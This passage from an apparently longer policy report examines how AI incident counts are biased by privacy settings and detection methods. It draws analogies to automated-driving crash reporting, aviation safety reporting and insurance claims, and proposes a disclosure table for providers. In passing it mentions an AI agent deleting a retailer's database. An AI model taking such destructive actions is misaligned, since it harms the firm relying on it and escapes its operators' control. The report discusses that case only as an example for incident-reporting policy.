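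American law on child abuse images requires providers to report apparent material that they find, but explicitly does not require them to search for it. If the government ordered such searches, courts might treat them as searches by the state, which normally need a warrant. Most of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026 therefore resulted from its choice to scan. A provider that did not scan could have sent almost no reports without breaking this law.

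Instead of universal storage, legislators could require customers on ZDR to keep their own logs for a short period and let an independent auditor examine a small random sample. In the million-account example, an audit of about 11,500 of the 200,000 hidden accounts was enough to measure common misuse. Even a small audit would expose some innocent people's conversations, and a hospital's or law firm's duty of confidentiality might rule it out. The law would therefore need exemptions, each of which would leave part of the hidden group unmeasured.

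### Crashes involving automated driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes, although some of these companies know far more about crashes than others. Its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

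A company must report once it receives notice of a crash, whether from the car, a customer's complaint or a news story. Robotaxi operators run their own fleets, so they should hear about nearly every crash. But most cars with driver-assistance systems are privately owned, and the manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Summary Report* on those systems warns that cars vary widely in their ability to record a crash and transmit the data.

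In the first ten months of data, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which may have raised its count. Its drivers may also have used the system more or crashed more often per mile. The counts are not enough to separate these explanations because the order does not require companies to report miles driven.

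Suppose two carmakers' fleets each have 1,000 reportable crashes in a year. The first carmaker learns of 900, mostly through telemetry. The second has no telemetry and learns of 150 through complaints, police and the press. The first therefore looks six times as dangerous. If the second added telemetry, its count could rise sixfold with no more crashes, and the first could lower its count by collecting less data.

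Companies mark on the reporting form how they learned of each crash, which offers a partial solution. An analyst could ignore remote data and compare only the crashes that came to light through complaints, police or the press. If 15% of each manufacturer's crashes came to light this way, each would have 150. But if the first manufacturer's customers rarely complained because they knew their cars had already sent data about the crash, the comparison would be unfair to the second. AI incident reports should also include a field for how the provider learned of the incident, so that analysts could compare a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps nothing.

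NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash to the scheme, sometimes with different details, and that it can't always match the reports. It said in an older version of its data page that some companies had classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), an agency presentation, counts 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, about one a day, in which a fully automated system had been engaged in the previous 30 seconds. Espeland states that the presentation makes no safety claims, which is appropriate because the count doesn't account for mileage. NHTSA's public charts now run to 15 May 2026, but the agency revised the reporting order in March 2025, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* seeks approval to continue the collection for three years with further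 modifications. Interpreting the trend therefore requires checking whether the same crashes still qualify for reporting.

### Confidential reports from insiders

Sometimes the only people who know about an incident are employees who fear the consequences of reporting it. American aviation has had a channel for such people since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days.

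*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI at NIST, the US standards agency, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The engineer who watched an agent delete the retailer's database could report it there, even if the firm had ZDR or ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The NIST database would also include near misses, which rarely become news.

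The waiver affects what people report, since pilots have more to gain from filing when they think a controller noticed their error. NASA warns against using the number of reports to infer how common a problem is. An AI version would probably attract fewer reports, since most software engineers have no licence to protect and many have signed confidentiality agreements. Legal protection against dismissal might matter more to them than a waiver. People planning fraud would not use the system, although their colleagues might.

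### Reports from users and victims

A victim's report doesn't depend on the provider's logs or on the privacy settings of the person who caused the harm. It may be the only evidence from someone who never used AI, such as a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image.

Victims can report an AI incident only if they realise that AI was involved and find somewhere to report it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public databases that accept reports from anyone but offer no incentive to submit them. As of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in one of them, the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene also suggest that fear of a privacy breach deters some people from reporting. If so, the people who chose the strictest privacy settings may also be the least likely to report incidents.

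Official channels may not gather much more information from the public. New York's new office must review the reports that developers send, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else. Both kinds are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the office will publish anonymised annual totals for the incidents it has reviewed, so a victim's report that it did not review would not be counted.

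### Public posts and donated conversations

People often post a chatbot's strangest answers on social media, and researchers can collect those posts without the provider's help. The posts may come from users who have opted out of training or who run an open-weight model at home. In 2024, screenshots of Google's AI search suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient spread widely. A plausible but wrong answer about tax registration would not have spread that way. Few people post conversations about self-harm or ones in which they did something illegal. Screenshots are also easy to fake and usually leave out earlier messages that might explain the reply. Posts are therefore useful for discovering new kinds of failure but not for estimating how common they are.

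Researchers can get closer to an incident rate when volunteers donate their full chat histories, which include uneventful conversations as well as failures. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their saved conversations, and the GDPR gives Europeans a right to a copy of their personal data. These files can include chats that OpenAI leaves out of Signals because the user opted out of training, but not chats the user has already deleted.

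Researchers could also ask donors about their privacy settings and compare the groups. No provider appears to have published such a comparison. Suppose 5,000 people donated their files, 1,000 of whom had opted out of training. If 13% of the opted-out donors had received seriously wrong advice, compared with 10% of the others, the study would have a fairly good chance of detecting the difference. It would not work for misuse. At 3 cases per 1,000 people, the researchers would expect only three cases among the opted-out donors, and people who misuse the system would be the least likely to donate.

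Donors may also delete embarrassing chats before sharing the rest, and people who refuse to share data with an AI company may refuse researchers too. If researchers recruited from a random sample of the population, they could at least measure how many people declined and how those people differed from donors in age, education and reported AI use. The WildChat collection had no such sample to compare its users with.

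### Insurance claims

An insured firm that loses money has a reason to disclose an incident it would otherwise keep quiet. To be paid, it may have to show the insurer its logs, including logs the AI provider never had. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling major claims and pool what they learn in a shared database. As a precedent, it cites medicine's Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice claims to develop safer practices.

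Much of this evidence is currently hard to identify. Most AI risk falls under what insurers call "silent coverage", meaning general cyber or liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer might have recorded a claim for the retailer's deleted database only as data loss. As insurers add exclusions for AI, claimants will have a reason to leave the agent out of their claims, and recorded AI claims could fall while losses rise.

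Claims also miss uninsured firms, losses below the deductible and harm that nobody can put a price on. A small firm may absorb a lost day of orders to avoid a higher premium. Insurers know how many policies they have sold, but that doesn't show how much each customer uses AI. The paper proposes that insurers get usage data from model providers. This would supply a denominator but require the customer's agreement.

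### A minimum disclosure

None of these sources can replace a provider's own records, and each would be easier to interpret if providers described what their records cover. With each incident count, a provider could publish the share of use it was able to examine (by product and privacy setting), the total amount of use, how it found the incidents, and what had changed in any of these since the last report.

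For the million-account example, the disclosure might look like this:

| Product and setting | Accounts | Can the provider examine past use? | Confirmed misuse | How the provider looks for it | Change since last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, history kept | 700,000 | Yes | 420 | Classifier, then human review | New classifier from 1 March |
| Chat, history deleted | 50,000 | No | Unknown | Real-time classifier only | None |
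| Developer, 30-day storage | 100,000 | Yes, for 30 days | 380 | Classifier, then human review | 20,000 fewer accounts |
| Developer, ZDR | 150,000 | No | Unknown | Real-time classifier only | 20,000 more accounts |

The table shows that 60% of developer accounts are hidden, which a reader could not learn from the headline figure of 800 cases in 800,000 accounts. It also shows that 20,000 accounts moved to ZDR, which might explain a fall in developer cases, and that there is a new classifier, which might explain a rise in chat cases. The reader still wouldn't know the misuse rate among hidden accounts but could calculate the overall rate under different assumptions about it.

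No provider appears to publish all of this today. OpenAI lists the groups it excludes from Signals but not their sizes. Anthropic separates its child-safety reports by detection method and gives the dates when models came under its retention rule. But it reports a total of 11.4 million banned accounts without stating what share of use it could examine under each privacy setting.

Providers may object that customer numbers are commercially sensitive, and a row covering only three banks could reveal something about each of them. Percentages, broad ranges and merged rows would address most of these concerns. Attackers would learn little, because providers already publish which products have zero data retention (ZDR).

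Regulators could also make the disclosure compulsory, at least for high-risk systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to produce a template for the post-sale monitoring plans that providers of such systems must write. The template could include these four items.
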